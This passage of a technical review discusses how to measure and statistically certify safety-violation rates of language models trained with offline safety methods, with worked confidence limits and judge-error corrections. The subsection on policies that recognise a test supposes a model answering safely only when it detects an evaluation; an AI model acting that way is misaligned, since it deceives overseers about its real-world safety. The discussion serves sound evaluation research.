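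The main results contain no violation rate, and the win rates can't supply one, even if we suppose again that the judge only separates safe answers from harmful ones and makes no mistakes. Let $a$ and $b$ be the violation rates of the starting model and the trained model, as before, and let $W$ be the win rate with a tie counted as half a win. Then

$$a - b = 2W - 1.$$

A win rate of 80.5% then means the violation rate fell by 61 percentage points. The SACPO model's violation rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the starting model gave harmful answers to 61% of the prompts, to 39%, if the starting model gave harmful answers to all of them.

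The real comparison is even less informative, because GPT-4 could also pick a winner between two safe answers. Under its instructions, an answer that was already harmless "has to try to bring more helpful information", so a model could raise its harmlessness win rate by making its safe answers more useful.

GPT-4's scores did contain an absolute judgement of safety, because the instructions required a score below 5 for an unsafe answer and above 5 for one that met the safety criteria. Counting the scores below 5 would have given a violation rate for every model in the table without any further scoring.

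Wachi and colleagues released a SACPO model and a P-SACPO model on Hugging Face, so other researchers can fill this gap by generating new responses from them and counting the harmful ones.

Most of the win rates have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less, which the paper presents as a test of statistical significance. But these standard deviations come from three repetitions in which GPT-4 judged the same answers again. They show that GPT-4 was fairly consistent, but not how much the win rates would change with other prompts.

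### How C-DPO selected a more harmful model

For C-DPO, Liu and colleagues set an upper limit of zero on the average cost and tested each model on 10,000 responses. The table adds two violation rates calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The first assumes that the costs follow a bell curve. The second assumes nothing about their distribution and is the highest rate consistent with the published average and standard deviation.

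| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Violation rate under a bell curve | Highest possible violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 71% | 100% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 75% | 100% |
| **C-DPO, λ = 0.4** | **4.26** | **−0.58** | **49%** | **99.9%** |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 22% | 63% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 13% | 43% |

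If the average cost is $-m$ with standard deviation $s$, Cantelli's inequality limits the violation rate to at most $s^2/(s^2+m^2)$. For the model with λ = 0.4, this limit rules out almost no rates because the average is so close to zero compared with the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues call the λ = 0.4 model the optimal policy under their limit, though they acknowledge that it gives more harmful responses than the λ = 1 model. If the bell curve is roughly right, the λ = 0.4 model gives about twice as many.

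This result follows from C-DPO's design, which keeps the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. The λ = 1 model's average cost was almost 9.5 points below the limit, and C-DPO used nearly all of that margin to gain 1.36 points of average reward. A developer who wanted fewer harmful responses would have to set a lower limit, but the paper gives no way to tell which average cost corresponds to a violation rate of, say, 5%.

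The researchers could have calculated the violation rate by counting points on their own plots, which show the cost and reward of individual test responses with a line at zero cost. Instead, they described the plots in words, writing for example that most of Beaver-v1's responses have costs below zero, the harmless side of the line.

The published sample responses include answers to a question about how to smuggle illegal goods across a border. The λ = 0.4 model gave numbered steps, including advice on hiding the goods from customs. The λ = 1 model mostly wrote about permits and customs declarations. Beaver-v1 also gave instructions, even though it had the lowest average cost.

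Another prompt asked why men make better leaders. Beaver-v1 agreed with the premise, and the λ = 0.4 model rejected it. A few selected examples can't establish a rate, but these show that the model with the lower average cost isn't safer on every prompt.

### What SafeDPO and BSO report

The papers on SafeDPO and BSO use a more suitable measure, the harmless ratio, which is one minus the violation rate. Nguyen and colleagues generated one response to each test prompt and compared BSO with SafeDPO, SACPO, Safe RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on both starting models, though its lead was smaller on Llama. Nguyen and colleagues plotted these results but did not report the percentages.

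In a second check on the Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 classified every response as safe or unsafe. BSO again came first on both measures. SafeDPO was relatively harmless but less helpful, and the supervised model was the least safe. The ranking is more credible because a cost model and a general model judge agreed on it, although the two could still share some errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the penalty $C$ from 5 to 50 on the Qwen model. With a small penalty, harmlessness barely improved. The best balance came at 30, and from 40 upwards both helpfulness and the harmless ratio fell. As with SACPO's λ, a stronger safety setting doesn't necessarily produce a safer model.

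Another setting controls how strongly the loss emphasises pairs in which the preferred response is safe and the other is not. Slight emphasis worked best, and strong emphasis made both measures fall sharply. The main Qwen results use the settings that did best in these comparisons, so they somewhat overstate BSO's performance if the comparisons used the test prompts.

### Different prompts and denominators

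Even red-team prompts can vary widely in how likely they are to draw a dangerous answer. One of SACPO's prompts is the statement that the crime rate of the poor is always high. Liu and colleagues drew their printed examples from 83 prompts, apparently the same set, which include the smuggling request and a remark about accidentally kicking a classmate and pretending it hadn't happened. Few models would give a dangerous answer to the remark about the classmate. If a quarter of a test set were this mild, a model that complied with every dangerous request would have a violation rate of only 75%.

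Using a different set of harmful requests can change the rate more. *Suan* reports that one DPO model's rate of harmful responses ranged from 4.7% to 18.4% across four such sets. Under a 5% limit, the model would have passed on one set and failed on the other three.

The number of prompts also limits a rate's precision. The smallest possible change is 1.2 percentage points with 83 prompts and more than 6 points with the 16 harmful prompts used to test *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*.

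Studies can also count the same responses in different ways. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 10% of the time on every prompt, and a study draws five responses to each, as in the C-DPO test. The share of harmful responses is 10%, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response is about 41%. A reported violation rate of 10% and a reported failure on 41% of prompts could therefore describe the same model.

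Repeated prompts cause a similar problem. Huang and colleagues used each distinct prompt in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set once. A study that generated a response for every entry would give more weight to prompts that appear in several entries.

### Different evaluators and starting models

C-DPO and MoCAN used the Safe RLHF team's first-version cost models, and BSO used the team's later unified model. The reported average costs may therefore be on different scales, and a borderline response could count as harmful under one model and harmless under the other.

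The model judges also had different tasks. SACPO's judge scored two answers against each other, considering 14 topics. BSO's judge classified one answer at a time using 13 criteria, which left out the item on controversial political topics. An answer that takes sides on a political question could therefore lose points with SACPO's judge but pass BSO's.

The SACPO and C-DPO results both include Beaver-v1, but this shared baseline doesn't make them comparable. GPT-4 judged the SACPO model with λ = 4 safer than Beaver-v1, and Beaver-v1 was safer than both C-DPO models by average cost. These results don't establish that SACPO is safer than C-DPO, because the first comparison used 83 red-team prompts and a judge that rewarded useful answers, while the second used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails and a cost model that had guided C-DPO's own training.

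The two methods also started from different models, which can change the result of the same training. Training Alpaca-7B for helpfulness alone left its harmlessness almost unchanged, with a win rate of 49.0%. When Wachi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and Pythia-6.9B, both models became clearly less safe. The Llama 2 experiment also used a different dataset, which may also have contributed to the result.

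### Sampling and response length

A language model picks each token at random, and developers can adjust the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens that together account for at least 90% of the probability.

Huang and colleagues generated MoCAN's test responses with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Liu and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for C-DPO with no cut-off. This difference matters because rare harmful responses often depend on unlikely tokens, which a top-p of 0.9 can exclude.

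Suppose a policy begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 92% of the time and with "Sure" 8% of the time, and every answer that begins with "Sure" is harmful.

| Sampling settings | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 8% |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.8% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% |

All three rows use the same policy. A violation rate measured with one set of sampling settings is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a product that uses different settings, particularly if users can change them.

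Violation rates also depend on response length, because a longer response has more room for harmful content. If each 100-token stretch of an answer had an independent 2% chance of containing harmful content, the rate would be 2% for answers of 100 tokens and almost 10% for answers of 500. Liu and colleagues stopped responses at 512 tokens, and Huang and colleagues also set a maximum length of 512. The rate excludes any harmful text that the model would have written after the cut-off.

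Cutting answers short can also raise the measured violation rate. A model may describe a dangerous procedure first and add warnings at the end, and a judge that would have accepted the full answer might reject one that stops before the warnings.

### How refusals can make a model look safe

A model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero, so a violation rate means little without a false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

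Evaluation methods differ in how they score refusals. In the harmless ratio, a refusal with a cost below zero counts the same as a safe and useful answer. SACPO's judge was supposed to prefer the useful answer, so a model that refused bluntly could lose comparisons without responding harmfully. The same change in behaviour could therefore improve a model's result in one study and worsen it in the other.

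In the *Suan* comparison, models trained with DPO or SafeDPO gave far fewer harmful responses on AdvBench, but they also refused many more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench.

DPO cut harmful responses from 42.6% to 5.6%, and the trained models refused 31.7% of the harmless test requests. To get the same cut by refusing requests at random, a developer would have to refuse 87% of all requests, including 87% of the harmless ones. The models had therefore learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to a considerable degree. But the harmful-response rate doesn't include false refusals, so a reader given only that rate would not know how many harmless requests the models refused.

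Whether this is a good trade-off depends on what people ask. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 500 are harmless but sound dangerous, and that the models respond to these as they did on the two benchmarks. The table leaves out the other 9,400 requests, which are ordinary.

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43 | 10 |
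| DPO | 6 | 159 |
| SafeDPO | 2 | 103 |
| IPO | 23 | 20 |
| Suan | 11 | 20 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO prevents 37 harmful responses but refuses 149 more harmless requests, about four for each harmful response prevented. Suan prevents 31 and adds only about 10 refusals. Switching from Suan to SafeDPO would prevent roughly another 10 harmful responses and add 83 refusals.

A developer whose users could cause serious harm might accept SafeDPO's refusals, but one building a medical or legal assistant might not, because many legitimate medical and legal questions sound alarming. DPO did worse than SafeDPO on both measures here, although it gave higher-quality answers on a general benchmark.

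The other studies measure helpfulness, but with prompts that wouldn't reveal this problem. Wachi and colleagues chose prompts that were unlikely to lead to harmful content, and Huang and colleagues used the same AlpacaEval category. At λ = 10, SACPO still beat its starting model on 62.7% of these prompts, so it hadn't become unhelpful in general. But a model can answer all of them well and still refuse a novelist's question about poisons.

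Nguyen and colleagues measured helpfulness as a reward model's average score on the same prompts they used to test safety. A high average suggests that the policy wasn't simply refusing everything, but it doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. They warn that stronger safety training may cause unwanted refusals of harmless requests. Checking whether BSO still leads SafeDPO once these refusals are counted would require running both models on a set such as OR-Bench and reporting the refusals next to the harmless ratio.

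## How can a held-out test establish that the constraint is met?

If 3% of the responses in a test are harmful, the policy's true violation rate could still be above 5%, because a test contains only a sample of what the policy might write. To claim that the policy meets a 5% limit, a developer needs to show that the upper confidence limit, a number that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, is at most 5%. The basic formulas are simple, but it is harder to correct for an imperfect evaluator and to avoid testing so many policies that one passes by luck.

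### The procedure

A held-out test of a finished policy has five steps:

1. The developer fixes the requirement, the prompts, the number of responses, the sampling settings and the evaluator. The developer also chooses $\delta$, the largest acceptable chance of passing a policy that violates the requirement.
2. The policy responds to the prompts, which had no role in training it or choosing it.
3. The evaluator scores each response.
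4. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit for the violation rate or the average cost.
5. The policy passes only if this limit is below the threshold.

With $\delta = 5\%$, the confidence limit falls below the true value in at most 5% of samples. A policy that violates the requirement can pass only when this happens, so it passes at most 5% of the time. This reasoning fails if the developer keeps generating responses until the limit falls below the threshold, because a bad policy then gets many chances to pass.

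### A confidence limit for the violation rate

Suppose $k$ of $n$ responses are harmful. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the rate $u$ at which a sample would contain $k$ or fewer harmful responses with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

When no response is harmful, this simplifies to $u = 1-\delta^{1/n}$. The red-team set used to test SACPO has 83 prompts. Even if a policy gave no harmful response to any of them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful responses would be 3.5% at 95% confidence, or about one in 28.

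The table shows how many responses a developer needs to establish, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%.

| Harmful responses found | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

These are the smallest tests that could succeed. A policy that meets the limit may still fail them, so a failed test doesn't show that the policy violates the limit. With 1,000 responses, a policy passes if at most 38 are harmful. A policy with a true rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4% would pass only about 41% of the time, even though it also meets the limit. With 5,000 responses, the policy with the 4% rate would pass about 96% of the time.

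### A confidence limit for the average cost

Costs can take any value, so the binomial formula doesn't apply to their average. Chittepu and colleagues give two alternatives in their paper on HC-RLHF. The first uses Student's t-distribution:

$$U_t = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average of $m$ measured costs, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is about 1.645 for a large sample and $\delta = 5\%$. The second uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires every cost to lie between two known values, $a$ and $b$:

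$$U_H = \bar c + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The C-DPO model with λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.70, measured on five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The Hoeffding row assumes that costs range from −40 to +40.

| Calculation | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Below zero? |
|---|---|---|
| t-based, 10,000 unrelated responses | −0.31 | Yes |
| t-based, if all five responses to a prompt have the same cost | +0.03 | No |
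| Hoeffding, 2,000 prompts | +1.61 | No |

Responses to the same prompt usually have similar costs, so the correct value is between those in the first two rows. A developer can avoid the problem by averaging the five costs for each prompt and treating the 2,000 averages as the data.

Hoeffding's limit is higher because it allows for any distribution of costs within the range. With an average cost of −0.58, the developer would need about 28,500 prompts to bring the limit below zero. The limit is also valid only if no cost can exceed the assumed maximum. Huang and colleagues observed that the scores of the cost model they used appear to be bounded, but the range observed in a sample doesn't guarantee that other scores will fall within it.

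The t-based limit assumes that the sample average roughly follows a bell curve, but rare extreme costs can make this assumption false. Suppose every response has a cost of −1, except for one in 10,000 with a cost of +20,000. The true average is about +1. A sample of 2,000 responses would miss the extreme cost 82% of the time and give an upper limit of −1.

### HC-RLHF and the Seldonian framework

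HC-RLHF makes such a test part of the training method. Chittepu and colleagues adapted it from the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 for machine learning in general. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

$$P\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data, $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns, and $g$ is the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found". This counts as safe, because the developer has no new policy to release and can go back to the old one.

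The guarantee covers every run of the algorithm, including those that end with "No Solution Found", so more than 10% of the returned policies can be unsafe even when $\delta = 10\%$. Suppose 100 training runs produce 90 policies just above the limit and 10 comfortably below it. The test would pass about nine of the first group and all ten of the second, so nearly half of the returned policies would be unsafe.

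HC-RLHF first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set. In one experiment there were 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. It then trains a policy online with reinforcement learning, under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\text{average cost} + K\times\text{standard deviation} \le d.$$

The value of $K$ depends on the batch size, the number of test prompts and $\delta$. If a batch consists of the 128 responses that the four processors handled together, $K$ is about 0.5, so the training target is an average cost about half a standard deviation below the limit. This margin makes the policy more likely to pass the test and allows for overfitting to the training prompts, which are used repeatedly.

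Finally, the policy responds to the 4,000 unused prompts, and HC-RLHF returns it only if the t-based upper bound on its average cost is within the threshold. The printed algorithm compares the costs with zero instead of the threshold, so anyone using a nonzero threshold must subtract it from the costs first.

### What the HC-RLHF experiments showed

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained 30 policies from Qwen2-1.5B, each on 1,000 prompts resampled from the same data. They set the cost limit to zero and allowed a failure rate of 10%. All 30 passed the safety test and also met the limit on a large separate set of prompts.

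If 30 independent trials produce zero failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the permitted 10%. The trials probably weren't fully independent, since their training data overlapped.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the safety test works, because the test never had to reject a policy. Removing it would have given the same result. A more demanding experiment would use policies with average costs slightly above the limit and count how often the test passes them.

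In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at five cost limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial, which the researchers acknowledge is not enough to establish a failure rate. The difference may simply reflect HC-RLHF's stricter training target. Running the same safety test on the Safe RLHF policies would probably have caught the two violations.

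GPT-4o-mini also favoured HC-RLHF in a comparison on 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's Llama response more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two policies were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

The guarantee applies only while users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that after release, harmful prompts could become more common or users could rephrase them to avoid detection. The guarantee also covers only the learned cost, whose zero point is partly arbitrary.

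### Testing a policy trained offline

A developer can apply the safety test to a model from SACPO, MoCAN, SafeDPO or any other offline method, because the test requires only a finished policy and prompts that didn't influence training or selection.

If the constraint is a required margin of improvement over the reference policy, both policies should respond to each test prompt. The developer subtracts the trained policy's cost from the reference policy's and calculates a lower confidence limit for the average difference. The trained policy passes if that limit is above the required margin. Based on their published 95% intervals, only two of the eight MoCAN models would have passed, so it makes sense to train for a stricter constraint than the one tested, as HC-RLHF does.

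### Correcting for evaluator error

The limits so far describe the evaluator's verdicts. To estimate the true violation rate, a developer must know how often the evaluator is wrong. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of safe responses that it passes. If it flags a share $f$ of all responses, the true rate $v$ is

$$v = \frac{f-(1-q_0)}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

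This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Suppose a judge flags 5% of responses, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The estimated true rate is

$$\frac{0.05-0.03}{0.80+0.97-1} = 2.6\%.$$

Out of 1,000 responses, about 26 are harmful, and the judge flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 safe responses, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

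The result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the true specificity were 98%, the estimate would be 3.8%, and if it were 96%, the estimate would be 1.3%. The judge's error rates themselves come from a limited number of human labels, so the confidence limit has to include that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

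$$\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{(1-v)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{v^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge has classified, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and harmful responses used to measure its errors. The table shows the formula's results for the example with $n = 2{,}000$, without an adjustment for small samples.

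| Human-labelled responses used to measure the judge's errors | Upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 3.6% |
| 1,000 safe and 50 harmful | 4.2% |
| 200 safe and 50 harmful | 5.3% |

With the smallest set of labels, the policy fails a 5% limit even though its estimated rate is 2.6%. Having the judge classify more responses would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels. Under their rule, this example would need about seven labelled safe responses for every harmful one.

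*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to the threshold instead of the rate. This judge would flag 6.85% of responses from a policy with a true rate of 5%. The test subtracts a margin for uncertainty from that 6.85% and passes the policy only if the flagged share is below the result. With labels for 200 safe and 50 harmful responses, the cut-off is 4.7%, so the policy, with 5% of its responses flagged, fails. With 1,000 labelled safe responses, the cut-off is 5.5% and the policy passes.

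Feng and colleagues tried this on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF data, using two Llama models as judges. The results broadly matched their theory, which predicts that the chance of passing a policy that violates the constraint stays close to the chosen 5%. A good judge made the test much more likely to pass policies that met the constraint.

A weaker judge can make the test worse than one that uses only the human labels. By Feng and colleagues' criterion, the judge in the example does so, because its 3% false alarm rate is about as high as the violation rate being measured. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.5% would improve the test.

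### When the error rates don't transfer

A judge's error rates measured on one policy's responses may not apply to another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new policy is more or less harmful than the one used for the labels, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But training can change which harmful responses remain, and this can change the judge's sensitivity. If the sensitivity in the example were 80% on the reference policy's responses but only 40% on the trained policy's, the true violation rate would be 5.4% instead of 2.6%.

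*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a worked example of a similar problem, in which two systems differ only in how accurately a judge scores their responses. Their measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's quality differed widely between the real models it judged. The study used biology questions and scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect. One judge scored 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval excluded the correct answer. These questions had known answers, so the size of the effect may differ for safety, but a developer should still measure the judge's errors on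 the trained policy's own responses.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a random sample of the trained policy's responses, the developer doesn't need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts with the judge's rate on a large sample and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a small one:

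$$\hat v = \text{judge's rate on the large sample} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{judge label)}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 10,000 responses. People label another 500 responses from the same policy and find 14 harmful, while the judge flags 26 of those 500. The correction is $(14-26)/500$, or −2.4 percentage points, so the estimated rate of harmful responses is 2.6%. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

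A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat v = h + w\,(f_{\text{large}} - f_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $h$ is the violation rate in the small sample according to human labels, and $f_{\text{large}}$ and $f_{\text{small}}$ are the violation rates in the two samples according to the judge. Setting $w = 0$ means the judge's labels don't affect the estimate, and $w = 1$ gives ordinary PPI. The best $w$ depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones.

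Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. The table applies their formulas to the judge in the example, assuming a true violation rate of 2.6% and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | Human labels needed to match 1,000 used alone |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2,170 |
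| Ordinary PPI | 1,340 |
| PPI++ with the best $w$ | 680 |

Two of the three corrections need more human labels than testing without the judge. PPI++ needs about a third fewer, and with the better judge, which has 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, it would need only about 210 labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests using a judge when the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and rejecting it below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds, at 0.32.

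Chen and colleagues applied these methods to two real model judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, using conversations for which people had already chosen the better of two responses. They treated only a random 10% of the human choices, about 40 to 50 per comparison, as available and used the methods to estimate the win rate based on human choices. A 90% interval should contain the true rate about 90% of the time, but for some pairs of models the intervals from the raw judge labels never did. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were about 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which are nearly useless for a win rate between 0 and 1.

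*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to measures of ranking quality and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment. Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common statistical tests and won't run with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that raw judge scores can be unsafe to use even when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

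The evidence on safety is more limited. Feng and colleagues included PPI in their Safe RLHF experiment, where it was usually more likely than their own test to pass a safe policy. Neither did as well as a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to narrow this gap by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. Their method lowers variance but introduces some bias. That can make an estimate more accurate overall, but a pass-or-fail test would have to account for the bias to keep its stated error rate.

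### Why people must label some responses that the judge passed

A second judge may miss the same harmful responses as the first. In an audit for *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people found 10 harmful responses that a safety judge had confidently classified as harmless. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, which was the same response. But GPT-5.6-sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses among the cases that the first judge would have delegated to another judge.

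A small human sample can also miss these cases. If 0.5% of the responses that a judge passes are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The usual PPI formulas rely on a bell-curve approximation and could then give a limit that is too low. For rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial limits instead. If none of the 300 sampled responses were harmful, the exact limit for the responses that the judge passed would be 1% at 95% confidence. The developer would then add the harm among the flagged responses, splitting $\delta$ between the two calculations.

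No correction can settle what counts as harm. For the two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the correction's target rate would be more than 5 percentage points higher using one annotator's labels than using the other's. The developer has to choose the labelling rule and a way to settle disagreements before the test.

### Testing many policies on the same prompts

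A developer who tries 20 values of λ could test all 20 policies and release one that passes. Suppose all of them slightly violate the constraint and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The same problem arises when choosing among 20 checkpoints (saved versions) from a single training run. Each confidence limit is valid only if the policy was chosen before its test result was known.

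The simplest fix is to use two sets of prompts. The developer compares the policies on the first set, picks one, and tests only that policy on the second. The comparison can be as informal as the developer likes, since it can't affect the validity of the test on the second set.

If there are too few prompts for this, the developer can divide $\delta$ by the number of policies (the Bonferroni correction). With 20 policies and an overall $\delta$ of 5%, each test uses 0.25%. Showing a rate below 5% then takes 117 responses without a violation instead of 59. In a test of 1,000 responses, a policy can give at most 31 harmful ones and still pass, down from 38.

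Each test can use the full 5% if the developer tests the policies in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure. The developer could start with the largest λ, which should give the safest policy, and move to smaller values. To pass any unsafe policy, the procedure must first pass the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, if the policy with the largest λ fails, the developer can't test any of the others.

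Retraining after a failed test is riskier. If the developer learns only that the policy failed, a Bonferroni correction for the planned number of attempts still works. But if the developer reads the harmful responses and adds similar examples to the training data, the next policy has effectively been trained on the test, so the developer needs new prompts to test it.

These rules also apply to the evaluator. A developer who tries several judges or instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with the human labels will probably overestimate its accuracy if they measure it on the same labels. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend using separate data to choose the judge, or applying a Bonferroni correction if that isn't possible.

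### Rare and severe harm

A limit of 5%, or even 0.1%, allows many harmful responses from a widely used model. Even if a policy responds harmfully to only one in 100,000 requests, a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about ten harmful responses daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test responses with no violations, and the evaluator would have to flag almost no harmless responses as harmful.

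Most safety tests sample only one or a few responses per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests and compared them with a single response made by always choosing the most likely token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
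|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model judge identified the harmful responses, and its false alarms may account for part of the increase because they add up over 10,000 responses. Still, the differences between models are large, and a test with one response per request would give Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same score and Phi-4 nearly the same.

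Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations towards those associated with harmful responses. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated rate is one in 10,000. The method could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

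Small changes to a request, even ones not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be wrong for another. A violation rate also doesn't measure severity, so a developer worried about catastrophic responses needs a separate, much stricter test for them.

### Policies that recognise a test

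Every confidence limit assumes that the policy responds to test prompts as it would to similar requests from users. Suppose a policy responds harmfully to 10% of dangerous requests from users, but in a test it classifies 70% of the prompts as part of a safety evaluation and answers all of those safely. The measured violation rate would be 3%, and the policy would easily pass a 5% limit in a large test.

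A model can behave more safely on a test than in use without being deceptive. Offline safety training often uses prompts from the same public dataset as the test, so the model may learn to be careful with the blunt style of red-team prompts without becoming equally careful with the way real users ask. Holding out some of the dataset's prompts doesn't help, because the held-out prompts share that style.

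A developer can look for the problem by writing each dangerous request in two forms, one like a benchmark prompt and one like an ordinary message, and comparing the violation rates. A large gap would show that the benchmark result doesn't carry over to ordinary use, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it does, because the policy might detect that both forms are tests. Reviewing a random sample of real conversations after release avoids relying on test prompts, but by then any harmful responses have already reached users.

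## Would another training run give the same result?

A held-out test result applies only to the policy that was tested. If the developer retrained on the same data with a different seed, the new policy might have a different violation rate. Papers on offline safety training rarely measure this difference because most train one model per setting.

### Three sources of variation

A measured violation rate varies by chance for three reasons. The training seed determines the order of the data and other random choices, so a new seed gives a new policy. The test prompts are a sample of those the developer could have used. Each response is one of many that the policy might have given to that prompt.

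Suppose a developer trains one model and tests it on $m$ prompts, with $k$ responses to each. The variance of the measured violation rate is roughly

$$\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{mk}.$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true violation rate between training runs, $\sigma_P$ measures how much the chance of a harmful response varies between prompts, and $\sigma_R$ measures the random variation between responses to the same prompt.

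The table shows a hypothetical case with an average violation rate of 3% and five responses per prompt. In percentage points, $\sigma_T$ is 2, $\sigma_P$ is 10 and $\sigma_R$ is about 14.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation with 1,000 prompts | Standard deviation with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 2.00 points | 2.00 points |
| Choice of prompts | 0.32 points | 0.10 points |
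| Sampling of responses | 0.20 points | 0.06 points |
| **All three** | **2.03 points** | **2.00 points** |

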